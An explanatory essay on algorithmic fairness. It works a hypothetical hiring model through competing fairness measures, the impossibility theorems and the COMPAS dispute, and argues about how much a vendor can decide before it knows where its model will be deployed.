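# Designing fair AI systems without knowing where they will be used, and how to learn the context

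## Fairness measures and the facts that make up a deployment context

Algorithmic fairness is the field of machine learning research that studies whether automated predictions and decisions treat individuals and groups justly. Much of the work concerns classifiers, programs that learn from past records to sort new cases into two classes, such as job applicants who are worth interviewing and those who are not. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) observe in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that the same classification method appears to suit predictions of who will reoffend, default on a loan or make a bad employee, and that programmers prize tools they can reuse.

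A vendor that builds one screening model, hoping to sell it to employers, banks and courts, has to set a fairness target before the first sale. The target consists of a measure, the groups to compare and the size of gap the vendor will tolerate between them. An employer, a bank and a court would each have reason to want a different target, and the vendor does not know which of them will use the model. It lacks the deployment context, which is the facts about a system's use that bear on fairness.

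### Five measures on one example

A protected attribute is a trait, such as sex or ethnicity, that law or morality restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. The list varies by place. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, lists the nine attributes in the UK's Equality Act 2010, which include age, disability, religion and pregnancy. The European Convention on Human Rights also includes language, political opinion, property and birth. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, uses the wider term "sensitive feature" instead, because a developer may want to compare groups that no statute covers, such as native and non-native speakers.

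The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome the model predicts. It often differs between groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) analysed Florida court records in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years.

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and that 50 of the A applicants and 20 of the B applicants are qualified. In each group, the vendor's model selects 80% of the qualified applicants (its true positive rate) and 10% of the unqualified ones (its false positive rate). Each applicant is either qualified or unqualified and either selected or rejected, and these four combinations are the cells of the confusion matrix.

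| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
| Qualified and rejected (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified and selected (false positives) | 5 | 8 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 45 | 72 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Share of all applicants selected | 45% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
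| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 89% | 67% |
| Share of rejected applicants who are qualified | 18% | 5% |

In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group, Y = 1 means the applicant is qualified, and Ŷ = 1 means the model selects the applicant. P(x | y) is the probability of x among the cases where y holds.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the model to select the same share of each group:

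P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The vendor's model fails because it selects 45% of group A and 24% of group B. A developer can report this gap as a difference of 21 percentage points or as a ratio of 24/45, about 0.53. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to this measure. It permits a firm to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect model, which here would select 50 people from A and 20 from B. To reach 45 selections in group B, the vendor would need to add 21 people, but only four of the 76 applicants the model rejected are qualified, so at least 17 of those added would be unqualified. Chouldechova still finds the measure well suited to hiring and university admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify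 for predicting crime.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that a qualified person has the same chance of selection in either group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalised odds adds the same requirement for unqualified people, which means equal false positive rates as well:

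P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The vendor's model satisfies both. A perfect model would too. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage over demographic parity, because the developer can then work toward fairness by improving accuracy for everyone.

Predictive parity turns the condition round. It starts from the people whom the model selected and requires the same share of them to be qualified in each group:

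P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The model fails this measure because 89% of the group A candidates it recommends are qualified, compared with 67% of the group B candidates. An employer who interviewed everyone on the list would notice the difference and might come to trust the model's recommendations less for group B.

Many models produce a score, S, instead of a yes or a no. Such a score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to:

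P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

A stricter version also requires the chance to equal the score, so that 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 are qualified. The vendor's model has in effect two scores, "select" and "reject", and it is miscalibrated at both, as the last two rows of the table show. With finer scores, a model can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity, as Chouldechova points out in general terms. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score is used to select everyone above 0.6. If the selected A applicants cluster around 0.9 and the selected B applicants around 0.7, a larger share of the selected A applicants will be qualified.

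So the vendor could truthfully advertise its model as fair by equalised odds, while a critic could use the same table to show that it is unfair by predictive parity or demographic parity. A more accurate model would not end the dispute, since no model can satisfy all five measures while the base rates differ. The table does not show who is right either. All five are observational measures, which a developer can compute from the joint statistics of predictions, outcomes, groups and features. Hardt and colleagues use the term "oblivious" for observational measures that, like these five, do not use the features.

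### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Lawyers also distinguish between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment, which British law calls direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when an employer rejects a well-qualified applicant for being too old. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, means applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. *Understanding Fairness*, an online guide for AI practitioners, illustrates disparate impact with Amazon's free same-day delivery. Amazon said it used no demographic data and chose postcodes with many Prime subscribers, but in 2016 Bloomberg reporters showed that the chosen areas disproportionately left out predominantly Black postcodes. Deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs is therefore a weak safeguard, because other features, such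 as an address, can carry the same information.

Demographic parity resembles disparate impact so closely that some researchers have defined disparate impact as a selection ratio below 0.8, a figure taken from a guideline of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US employment regulator. Selbst and colleagues reject this definition. In US employment law, the 80% comparison is only the first step of the inquiry. The employer can respond that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the claimant can reply that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. The vendor's ratio of 0.53 would therefore be grounds for questioning an employer, but the outcome would depend on facts about the job.

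### The parts of a deployment context

*Understanding Fairness* lists questions for practitioners to ask about an application, such as what its ultimate aim is and what a false positive means for different users. Most such questions concern one of five things.

The first facts to establish are what decision the system informs and what harm its errors do. Selbst and colleagues contrast a résumé screen with a criminal court. Wrongly passing a candidate creates a little extra work for the employer, since an interview follows, while wrongly rejecting one ends that candidate's chances. In court, a false positive can keep someone locked up. The employer therefore has reason to equalise true positive rates, and the court to equalise false positive rates. The appropriate measure can differ even within the justice system. Chouldechova notes that a high risk score may bring a stricter penalty in sentencing,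 whereas US federal courts use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to direct efforts at reducing risk, so a high score may bring help. When a high score brings help, false negatives matter more because the people the tool misses go without it.

The population matters because most of the measures depend on base rates. If half of group B's applicants had been qualified and the model's error rates had stayed the same, it would have selected 45 people from each group, and the table would have shown no gaps. A vendor aiming for demographic parity would have nothing to correct for that client but a lot to correct for the client in the example. Fairlearn's guide makes a similar point about a model that moves from screening applicants for nursing jobs to screening them for information technology jobs, where the skills and the balance of men and women are different. The population also determines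 which groups to compare and whether each is large enough for a reliable comparison.

People usually decide how to act on a model's output. Selbst and colleagues report that judges follow risk scores inconsistently, and a promise that racial disparity will stay under some limit can fail when a judge departs from the recommendations. Suppose a hiring manager interviews all 45 people from group A on the model's list and a random half of the 24 from group B. Qualified A applicants still have an 80% chance of an interview, but the chance for qualified B applicants falls from 80% to 40%, even though the model has not changed. If the deployer's staff behave like this, the fairness target has to cover the interviews as well as the model's selections.

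What "qualified" means depends on where the records come from. Developers rarely have data on the exact thing they want to predict, so they use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. Fairlearn's examples include exam results as a proxy for a teacher's effectiveness and the cost of care as a proxy for the benefit to a patient. In the vendor's records, "qualified" may mean that a past manager rated the person highly. If those managers underrated people from group B, more than 20 of the B applicants are actually qualified, and the 80% only measures agreement with the managers' ratings. Equalised odds would then equalise the wrong quantity. The vendor might look for a better label or use demographic parity, which doesn't need one.

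The last facts to consider are the setting's law and history. The law determines which attributes are protected and whether an unintended gap carries liability, and in the United States it shifted in 2026. The CFPB issued a rule, effective from 21 July, asserting that the statute against credit discrimination does not cover disparate impact, according to the consumer-law organisation NCLC. Opponents have challenged the rule in at least two lawsuits, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* covers the later one. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring. A ratio of 0.53 can therefore expose an employer and a bank to different legal risks, and that difference may change within a year. History also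 affects the choice of fairness target, independently of any statute. One reason Selbst and colleagues give for equalising false positives in criminal justice is that disparities there would further entrench an underclass of prisoners drawn mainly from minorities.

The size of an acceptable fairness gap depends on the facts of the deployment context as much as the choice of measure does. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) cites work on fairness practice at LinkedIn which concluded that nobody can specify in the abstract which gaps call for action, because that depends on the product and the population it serves.

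### Who lacks which part

Toolkit authors know none of these five facts when they publish formulas for use with any classifier on any data. According to Fairlearn's guide, no mathematical method can settle a conflict between measures, and some situations may have no suitable measure. The developers who install the toolkit are left to choose, and they struggle with it. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), a study of how software projects use fairness libraries, found that developers have not yet mastered what fairness means in a given context.

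A vendor of a finished model, the provider, is better placed because it knows where its training records came from and usually knows what kind of decision its product supports, unless it sells to employers, banks and courts alike. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, knows its own applicants, staff habits and jurisdiction, but it is doubtful that these facts reach the person who picks the fairness measure. The interviews in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) indicate that technical staff make most decisions about fairness, and that many teams rely on general performance figures or measure nothing.

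Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do not know what decision their model will be used for either. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) says that they can publish context-agnostic figures on how performance varies with social traits, but that fairness depends on the population, the decision and how a deployer builds the model into a larger system. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) asks for a statement of what to measure that specifies the scale, the concept, the outputs to examine and the relevant population. A developer with no particular use in mind can name a scale and a concept, but has to guess the population. Often there is also no confusion matrix to use. A chatbot that drafts letters and answers history questions does not select or reject anyone, and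 the matrix's four cells cannot record the harms that Fairlearn's guide lists for such systems, which are stereotyping and the erasure of whole groups from an answer.

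## Can a fairness measure be chosen before the use is known?

There is a simple argument that a vendor cannot choose a fairness measure before it knows its customers. Plausible measures conflict, so a model that satisfies one will usually violate another. Proofs of the conflict give no reason to prefer either measure. People who prefer one appeal to the harm that each kind of error does, and to whether a difference between groups is justified. Both depend on the facts and values of a particular setting, which the vendor doesn't know yet.

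### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova derived the conflict from an identity that holds in every confusion matrix. It links the base rate (p) to the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR, the share of qualified people the model rejects) and the positive predictive value (PPV, the share of selected people who are qualified). Predictive parity requires equal PPVs across groups, while equalised odds requires equal FPRs and FNRs.

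In a group of N people, pN are qualified and the model selects a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN × (1 − FNR) true positives. The other (1 − p)N are unqualified and the model selects a share FPR of those, which makes (1 − p)N × FPR false positives. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Dividing the first count into the second must give the same ratio, and solving for FPR yields:

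FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the hiring model in the earlier example, this comes to 1 × 1/8 × 0.8 = 10% in group A and 1/4 × 1/2 × 0.8 = 10% in group B. The first factor is four times as large in group A because group A has a higher base rate. The error rates can match only if the middle factor is four times as large in group B, so the PPV is 89% in group A and 67% in group B.

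Suppose the vendor requires a PPV of 89% in both groups. If it keeps the true positive rate at 80%, the false positive rate in group B has to fall to 2.5%, a quarter of the rate in group A. If it instead keeps the false positive rate at 10%, it needs a true positive rate of 320% in group B, which is impossible. The conflict would disappear if the base rates were equal, or if the model never selected an unqualified person, since the middle factor would then be zero, but a vendor can't count on either.

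Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Their condition A is the stricter version of calibration within groups. Condition B requires people without the outcome to have the same average score in each group, and condition C requires the same for people with the outcome. B and C extend equal error rates from yes-or-no predictions to scores. They showed that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

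To prove this, let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Conditions B and C make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = p(1 − x + y). Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this equation only if y = 0 and x = 1, which is perfect prediction.

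All three conditions can hold when base rates are equal, but the score that Kleinberg and colleagues use to show this gives everyone the same number, the base rate, so it can't help select anyone. Tolerating small gaps doesn't help much either, because they also proved that a score can come close to satisfying all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. More data would not help unless it made prediction perfect, since the theorem holds even when the developer knows the true chance of the outcome for every combination of features. The result also applies to a judge who estimates risk by intuition.

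*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022), a blog post, points out that calibration by group is compatible with equal error rates, so the theorems rule out less than people sometimes suppose. The vendor could replace the output "select" with a score of 89% for group A and 67% for group B, and "reject" with 18% and 5%. Each score would then match the true share of qualified people, and a cutoff of 50% would select the same applicants as before, so the error rates would stay equal. Predictive parity would fail. Condition C would also fail, because qualified applicants would average 75% in group A and 54% in group B. The vendor would also have to use each applicant's group to compute the score, which the law may forbid in some settings.

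### The COMPAS dispute

Both theorems bear on a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. It scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from a questionnaire that covers topics such as prior arrests, employment and housing, but not race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled high-risk, and Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both races, and other researchers added that the scores were calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues read the dispute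 as ProPublica objecting that COMPAS violated B and C, and its defenders answering that it satisfied A.

Chouldechova's identity explains much of the gap. The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the factor p/(1 − p) is 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. If the PPVs and FNRs had been equal, the FPR for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times as high. The actual difference was larger because the FNRs differed too. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at the higher cutoff they suggested.

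Northpointe could have closed the gap in FPRs only by creating another disparity. Chouldechova calculated that keeping the PPVs equal while lowering the FPR for Black defendants to the white level would have raised their FNR to around 0.7, so the tool would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. If both groups had instead had the white defendants' error rates, the identity implies that 70% of the Black defendants labeled high-risk would have reoffended, compared with 59% of the white ones, and a judge would have had reason to take the same label more seriously for a Black defendant. Chouldechova thinks unequal PPVs may be the better choice in at least some cases, since the alternatives can reduce the disparity among people who do not reoffend while increasing it among people who do.

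### What decides between measures

Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend which condition to give up. Selbst and colleagues go further, arguing that no purely mathematical method can choose between conflicting definitions. Even complete statistics might not be enough to decide, because two settings can have identical figures and still need different treatment.

Chouldechova imagines a court that gives the maximum sentence to everyone labelled high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, Black defendants then receive longer sentences on average than white defendants. The difference equals the gap between the maximum and minimum sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates (FPR). If the maximum is ten months longer than the minimum and the FPRs differ by 20 percentage points, the average sentences differ by two months. This calculation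 depends on a sentencing rule, which the developer of a risk score does not write. If a high score brought help instead of prison, the same 20-point difference would favour the group with the higher FPR.

The hiring example provides a test of the contrast Selbst and colleagues draw between résumé screening and criminal justice. Suppose the vendor sets a stricter cutoff for group B to pursue predictive parity, and the model now selects nine B applicants, eight of whom are qualified.

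| | Group A | Group B, original cutoff | Group B, stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 45 | 24 | 9 |
| PPV | 89% | 67% | 89% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 1.25% |

In hiring, the stricter cutoff does serious harm because it gives a qualified B applicant half the chance of a qualified A applicant. The new gap in false positive rates hardly matters, since a false positive only means that the employer interviews an unqualified applicant. Suppose instead that the same table describes a bail tool, where "qualified" means that the defendant would commit a crime if released and "selected" means that the judge detains them. The same gap in false positive rates now means that a harmless defendant from group A is eight times as likely to be locked up as a harmless defendant from group B.

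So the harm of each error affects which measure is appropriate, as the argument requires, but it doesn't always settle the choice. Someone who thinks mainly of future victims might object most to the dangerous B defendants the bail tool now misses. Chouldechova cites estimates that, in settings of interest for such tools, a false negative does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a false positive. Two people who know everything about a court could still disagree about its fairness target. To choose well, they would need to know the context and have a way to settle differences in values.

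Whether a disparity is justified also depends on the setting. *Understanding Fairness* gives the example of an Olympic trial that requires applicants to run 10 kilometres in 40 minutes. Hardly any very elderly applicants would pass, and someone who saw only the data might suspect bias. The requirement is justified for the trial but would be indefensible for an office job. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, treats why a difference between groups is objectionable, and which groups to worry about, as normative questions.

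The legal scholar Peter Westen made this point more generally in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that the principle of treating like people alike has no content until some outside value determines which people and which treatments are alike. Once we have that value, it determines how people should be treated, and the principle is superfluous. Each measure in the hiring example also depends on a choice about which people to treat as alike. Demographic parity treats all applicants as alike, equal opportunity treats qualified applicants as alike, and predictive parity compares people whom the model selected. The formulas give no reason to prefer one of these comparisons.

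Critics replied that Westen had shown only that equality is insufficient. Under the principle, a decision-maker still needs a reason to treat people differently, even if the reason has to come from elsewhere. This seems right, and it means a vendor can report gaps between groups before it knows which gaps are unjust. The philosopher Michele Loi and co-authors similarly propose that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes face different statistical prospects because of morally arbitrary traits. This principle may hold everywhere, but someone who knows the decision has to specify which features justify unequal outcomes.

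### Five traps and a stronger claim

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that researchers fall into when they separate a fairness method from its social setting. The most relevant to choosing a measure is the formalism trap, the mistake of thinking that a formula can capture the whole meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure, culture and political disagreement. For example, an employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, while one who fires the same person for another reason may not. The outcome is the same in both cases, so a measure that compares outcomes can't distinguish them.

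The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. A risk tool outputs a score, but a defendant cares whether the judge releases them, sets bail or detains them. Developers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a method in a setting where its assumptions fail. This can happen within a single field, since two court districts may have different concerns about fairness.

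Developers fall into the ripple effect trap when they overlook how a new tool changes the people and institutions around it. Judges might defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion by a private company. A score for dangerousness may also lead a court to give more weight to keeping people off the streets, which is only one of at least seven recognised purposes of punishment. The solutionism trap is the assumption that the solution must be a model. If people still dispute what fairness requires, or the setting is too complex to model, it may be better not to build one.

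These traps support the claim that social context must determine the choice of measure. Selbst and colleagues go further and argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that ascribing it to a tool on its own is a category error. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) similarly argue in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that racial discrimination arises from COMPAS only when judges act on its scores.

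In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) says a predictive algorithm can be fair even if people put it to unfair or nefarious uses. He adds that a belief may wrong someone before anyone acts on it. In 1995 the African American historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Some philosophers would say her assumption about him was objectionable, whatever she then did. If they are right, a prediction might wrong someone too, and the stronger claim is mistaken.

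The argument about choosing a measure doesn't need the stronger claim. A vendor might be able to build a predictor that is fair in Hedden's sense and still not know which measure a deployer's decisions should satisfy. Hedden's claim about which measures fairness requires is the more serious challenge to the argument.

### Is calibration required everywhere?

Hedden rejects the assumption that we have reason to satisfy all the conflicting measures. He imagines a population in which each person is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. An algorithm has to predict whose coins will land heads. It uses each label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No one could predict better, and the algorithm ignores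 which room a person is in.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the coins | 12 at 0.75 and 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6 and 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration within groups. These violations occur even though the base rates are equal, because room A mostly has clear cases and room B has close calls, and even the best predictor makes more mistakes about close calls. Since Hedden regards the algorithm as perfectly fair, he concludes that none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for fairness. He finds it plausible that calibration is necessary, because without it the same score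 would be different evidence about people in different groups.

If Hedden is right, the first step of the argument against choosing a measure early is weaker, because the measures that conflict with calibration are not requirements of fairness. A vendor could then adopt calibration without asking who the customer is. But his conclusion covers only predictions and leaves open what fairness requires of decisions. He accepts that violating the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness, that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and that the best remedy for an unjust result might be to use different thresholds for different groups.

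Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that Hedden's coin example is unlike most machine learning. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, whereas COMPAS rates a defendant by what other defendants did, much as an insurer might charge a careful driver more because people of the same age have accidents. Viganò and colleagues hold that judging someone by other people's conduct is wrong unless something justifies it, and that the justification may require the harm of misclassification to fall proportionately on different groups. Equalised odds might be a way to secure that, though they argue only that Hedden has given no reason to rule it out.

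Their objection is stronger against the coins than against a second version of the case. In that version, Hedden asks the reader to take any perfectly calibrated algorithm that predicts real behaviour, such as reoffending, and to assign the people it scores to two rooms at random. The error rates may again differ between the rooms, but it is hard to see how the algorithm could be unfair to anyone because of their room. That algorithm may well have learned from other people's records. The second version still lacks a history of oppression attached to the rooms, as Hedden acknowledges of the first. Someone who thinks that such a history changes what fairness requires can therefore reject the inference from rooms to races.

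Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes a common defense of calibration, that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for some of them will be miscalibrated for others. Suppose that 16 of the 24 B applicants with a score of 67% are qualified. If 12 of the 24 are under 40 and 10 of those are qualified, the qualified share is 83% among the younger applicants and 50% among the older ones. A manager who reads the score as an older applicant's chance of being qualified will overestimate that chance, even though the score is calibrated for group B.

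Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because any other predictor is miscalibrated for the group of people it gets wrong. Hu concludes that nobody can say what a score means for an individual without first justifying a choice of group. I think this is the most damaging objection to a vendor's hope for a universal rule, because the choice of groups depends on the deployment context.

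Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that fairness requires calibration. He argues that people do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

Calibration is also a weak requirement. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt showed in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that ordinary training produces group calibration in many settings, and that the learned score violates demographic parity and equalised odds more strongly as it approaches the best possible score. A calibrated score can even be useless for comparing applicants within a group. If the vendor scored every A applicant 50% and every B applicant 20%, the scores would match the groups' base rates exactly, but an employer with a cutoff of 40% would interview everyone in group A and nobody in group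 B.

### What a provisional default can do

Vendors have to ship something, and the choice of a default is easier if they leave the final decision to the deployer. Scantamburlo and colleagues propose a division of labour between a "prediction-modeler", who estimates probabilities, and a "decision-maker", who chooses the measure, the groups and the thresholds. Their main example is a bank that earns α if a borrower repays, loses β if the borrower defaults, and could earn γ by investing the money elsewhere. Lending is worthwhile if the chance of repayment, p, satisfies:

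p > (β + γ)/(α + β)

A vendor that doesn't know these amounts can't give the bank a sensible yes or no. It also can't promise that the answer will be fair. Hedden's rooms show this if we read the labels as chances of repayment. When γ is zero, a bank that stands to gain 40 or lose 40 on each loan has a threshold of 0.5, and lends to 60% of room A and 50% of room B. If the possible gain is only 20, the threshold rises to 0.67, and the bank lends to 60% of room A and nobody in room B. The scores are the same and equally well calibrated in both cases.

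Scantamburlo and colleagues therefore want the vendor to provide probabilities, along with the model's performance figures, a calibration function for each group, and the distribution of probabilities within each group. With these, a deployer can work out which thresholds satisfy its chosen fairness measure while giving up as little as possible. For demographic parity or equal opportunity, the best rule is a separate minimum score for each group. For predictive parity, the best rule can be perverse. If the required positive predictive value is below a group's base rate, the rule selects people from that group who score below a cutoff and passes over its most promising members. A vendor that built predictive parity into its product might impose such a rule on a client who would not have chosen it.

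This is a good default because it leaves the deployer free to choose, but the vendor still needs to know some of the context. The vendor cannot calibrate for a group that nobody has named, and Scantamburlo and colleagues expect the deployer to name the groups and the outcome to predict. The distributions come from the vendor's data and may not describe the deployer's applicants. Separate thresholds for different groups may also be unlawful where the deployer operates.

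A default can also flag possible unfairness. The vendor might report the gaps between commonly protected groups on several measures and ask for an explanation of any large gap. US employment law uses the 80% comparison in a similar way, to open an inquiry but not to decide it. The lack of a large gap is only weak evidence of fairness, because the model may have learned from biased records or the deployer's staff may apply its scores unevenly. The vendor also cannot say how large a gap is tolerable.

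A vendor can choose a more specific default when it knows more about how its system will be used. One that sells only to employers knows that a wrongful rejection is usually the error that harms applicants most, and could reasonably start with equal opportunity. It would still have to revisit that choice for an employer with unreliable performance records or a legal duty to consider selection rates. A city that builds a model for a single purpose, as Amsterdam did for welfare, can choose a measure for that purpose from the start.

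The main danger of a default measure is that people stop considering alternatives. Selbst and colleagues warn that labelling reusable code "fair" encourages others to adopt it without checking whether it suits their setting. A vendor can reduce that risk with a narrower description, such as "calibrated for men and women on applications to three retailers in 2025", so that a hospital or a bank can see what it would have to check again.

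## What data alone can and cannot show about fairness

A vendor that does not yet know its customers can still use whatever records it has to measure the gaps between groups and determine whether chance could explain them. The records alone do not show what caused a gap, whether it is justified, or whether the recorded outcome is the one that matters.

### The size of a gap

The vendor's hiring model had a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, but the two rates rest on only 50 qualified A applicants and 20 qualified B applicants. If these people are a random sample of future applicants, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is:

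√(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/20) ≈ 0.106

A 95% confidence interval for the difference therefore runs from about −21 to +21 percentage points. The model looks perfectly fair by equal opportunity, but the true gap could be large in either direction. The gap in selection rates, 45% against 24%, is calculated from all 200 applicants, and its interval runs from about 8 to 34 points. The vendor can be fairly confident that this gap is real, but not that it is close to 21 points. With a hundred times as many applicants, both intervals would be a tenth as wide.

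Data can also show what a fairness measure would cost. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with each person's race and whether they defaulted (fell at least 90 days behind on any debt) over the next 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender that profits from customers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. With one cutoff for everyone, the lender would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit, but non-defaulting Black customers would be much less likely to qualify than non-defaulting white or Asian customers. The lender would earn 92.8% of the maximum under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

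These figures would help a lender choose between measures, but they depend on what counts as a default. People with a score of 620, a common cutoff for the best loans, had an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a given new loan.

In their theoretical work, Hardt and colleagues assume that an auditor knows the joint distribution exactly, with no sampling error. Collecting more records would therefore not remove the limits they found.

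### Two explanations for the same figures

Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios that look identical in the data but seem to call for different judgements. Either could describe a lender whose applicants fall into two equally large groups, A = 1 and A = −1. Y is 1 if an applicant would repay and −1 if not.

In Scenario I, repayment is correlated with group membership:

P(Y = y | A = a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2ay))

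So 88% of group 1 would repay, compared with 12% of group −1. The lender sees two features. X₁ reveals the applicant's group but adds nothing else about repayment. The language spoken at home might be such a feature. For simplicity, X₁ = A. X₂ is a noisy record of the applicant's own financial conduct. It is given by X₂ = Y + N(0, 1), where N(m, 1) is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. The most accurate score is R* = X₁ + X₂, because knowing the group improves the prediction. The most accurate score that satisfies equalised odds is R̃ = X₂, which does not use the group.

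In Scenario II, the lender sees one feature, X₃, such as income. It differs between the groups, and it alone determines the chance of repayment:

P(Y = y | X₃ = x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2yx))

Within group a, income X₃ comes from N(a + 1, 1) with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2a)), and otherwise from N(a − 1, 1). The most accurate score is income, R* = X₃. The most accurate score that satisfies equalised odds is R̃ = X₃ − A, which lowers the score of everyone in the richer group and raises the score of everyone in the poorer one.

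The proof that A, Y, R* and R̃ have the same joint distribution in both scenarios starts with R*. In Scenario I, R* = a + Y + N(0, 1), so it follows N(a + 1, 1) for people who would repay and N(a − 1, 1) for people who would not. These two kinds of people occur with the same probabilities that Scenario II assigns to its two income distributions, so R* has the same distribution within each group in both scenarios.

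The chance of repayment at a given R* is also the same in both scenarios. In Scenario I, the probability of Y = y in group a is proportional to e^(ay), and the likelihood of X₂ given Y = y is proportional to e^(yX₂). By Bayes' rule, the probability of y given both features is proportional to the product of these two terms, e^(y(a + X₂)) = e^(yR*). The chance of repayment is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−2R*)) in both groups, as in Scenario II. Since R̃ = R* − A in both scenarios, R̃ matches too.

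Suppose the lender approves everyone whose R* is above zero. An auditor would find these figures in either scenario:

| | Group 1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 88% | 12% |
| Approved | 92% | 8% |
| True positive rate | 98% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 2% |

One approved applicant from group 1 has an R* of 1.5, and one rejected applicant from group −1 has an R* of −0.5. In Scenario I, both have the same financial record (X₂ = 0.5), and the lender has separated them by the language they speak at home, which looks like profiling. In Scenario II, the approved applicant simply has a higher income.

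The equalised-odds score, R̃, has the opposite problem. It seems natural in Scenario I, where it uses only the financial record. In Scenario II, two applicants with an income of 0.5 (measured from the average) both have a 73% chance of repaying, but R̃ is −0.5 for the one from group 1 and 1.5 for the one from group −1. Hardt and colleagues defend this as a kind of affirmative action. Because income predicts repayment imperfectly, R* is more strongly correlated with group membership than repayment is. The adjustment moves the burden of that uncertainty to the lender, who can respond by collecting better data.

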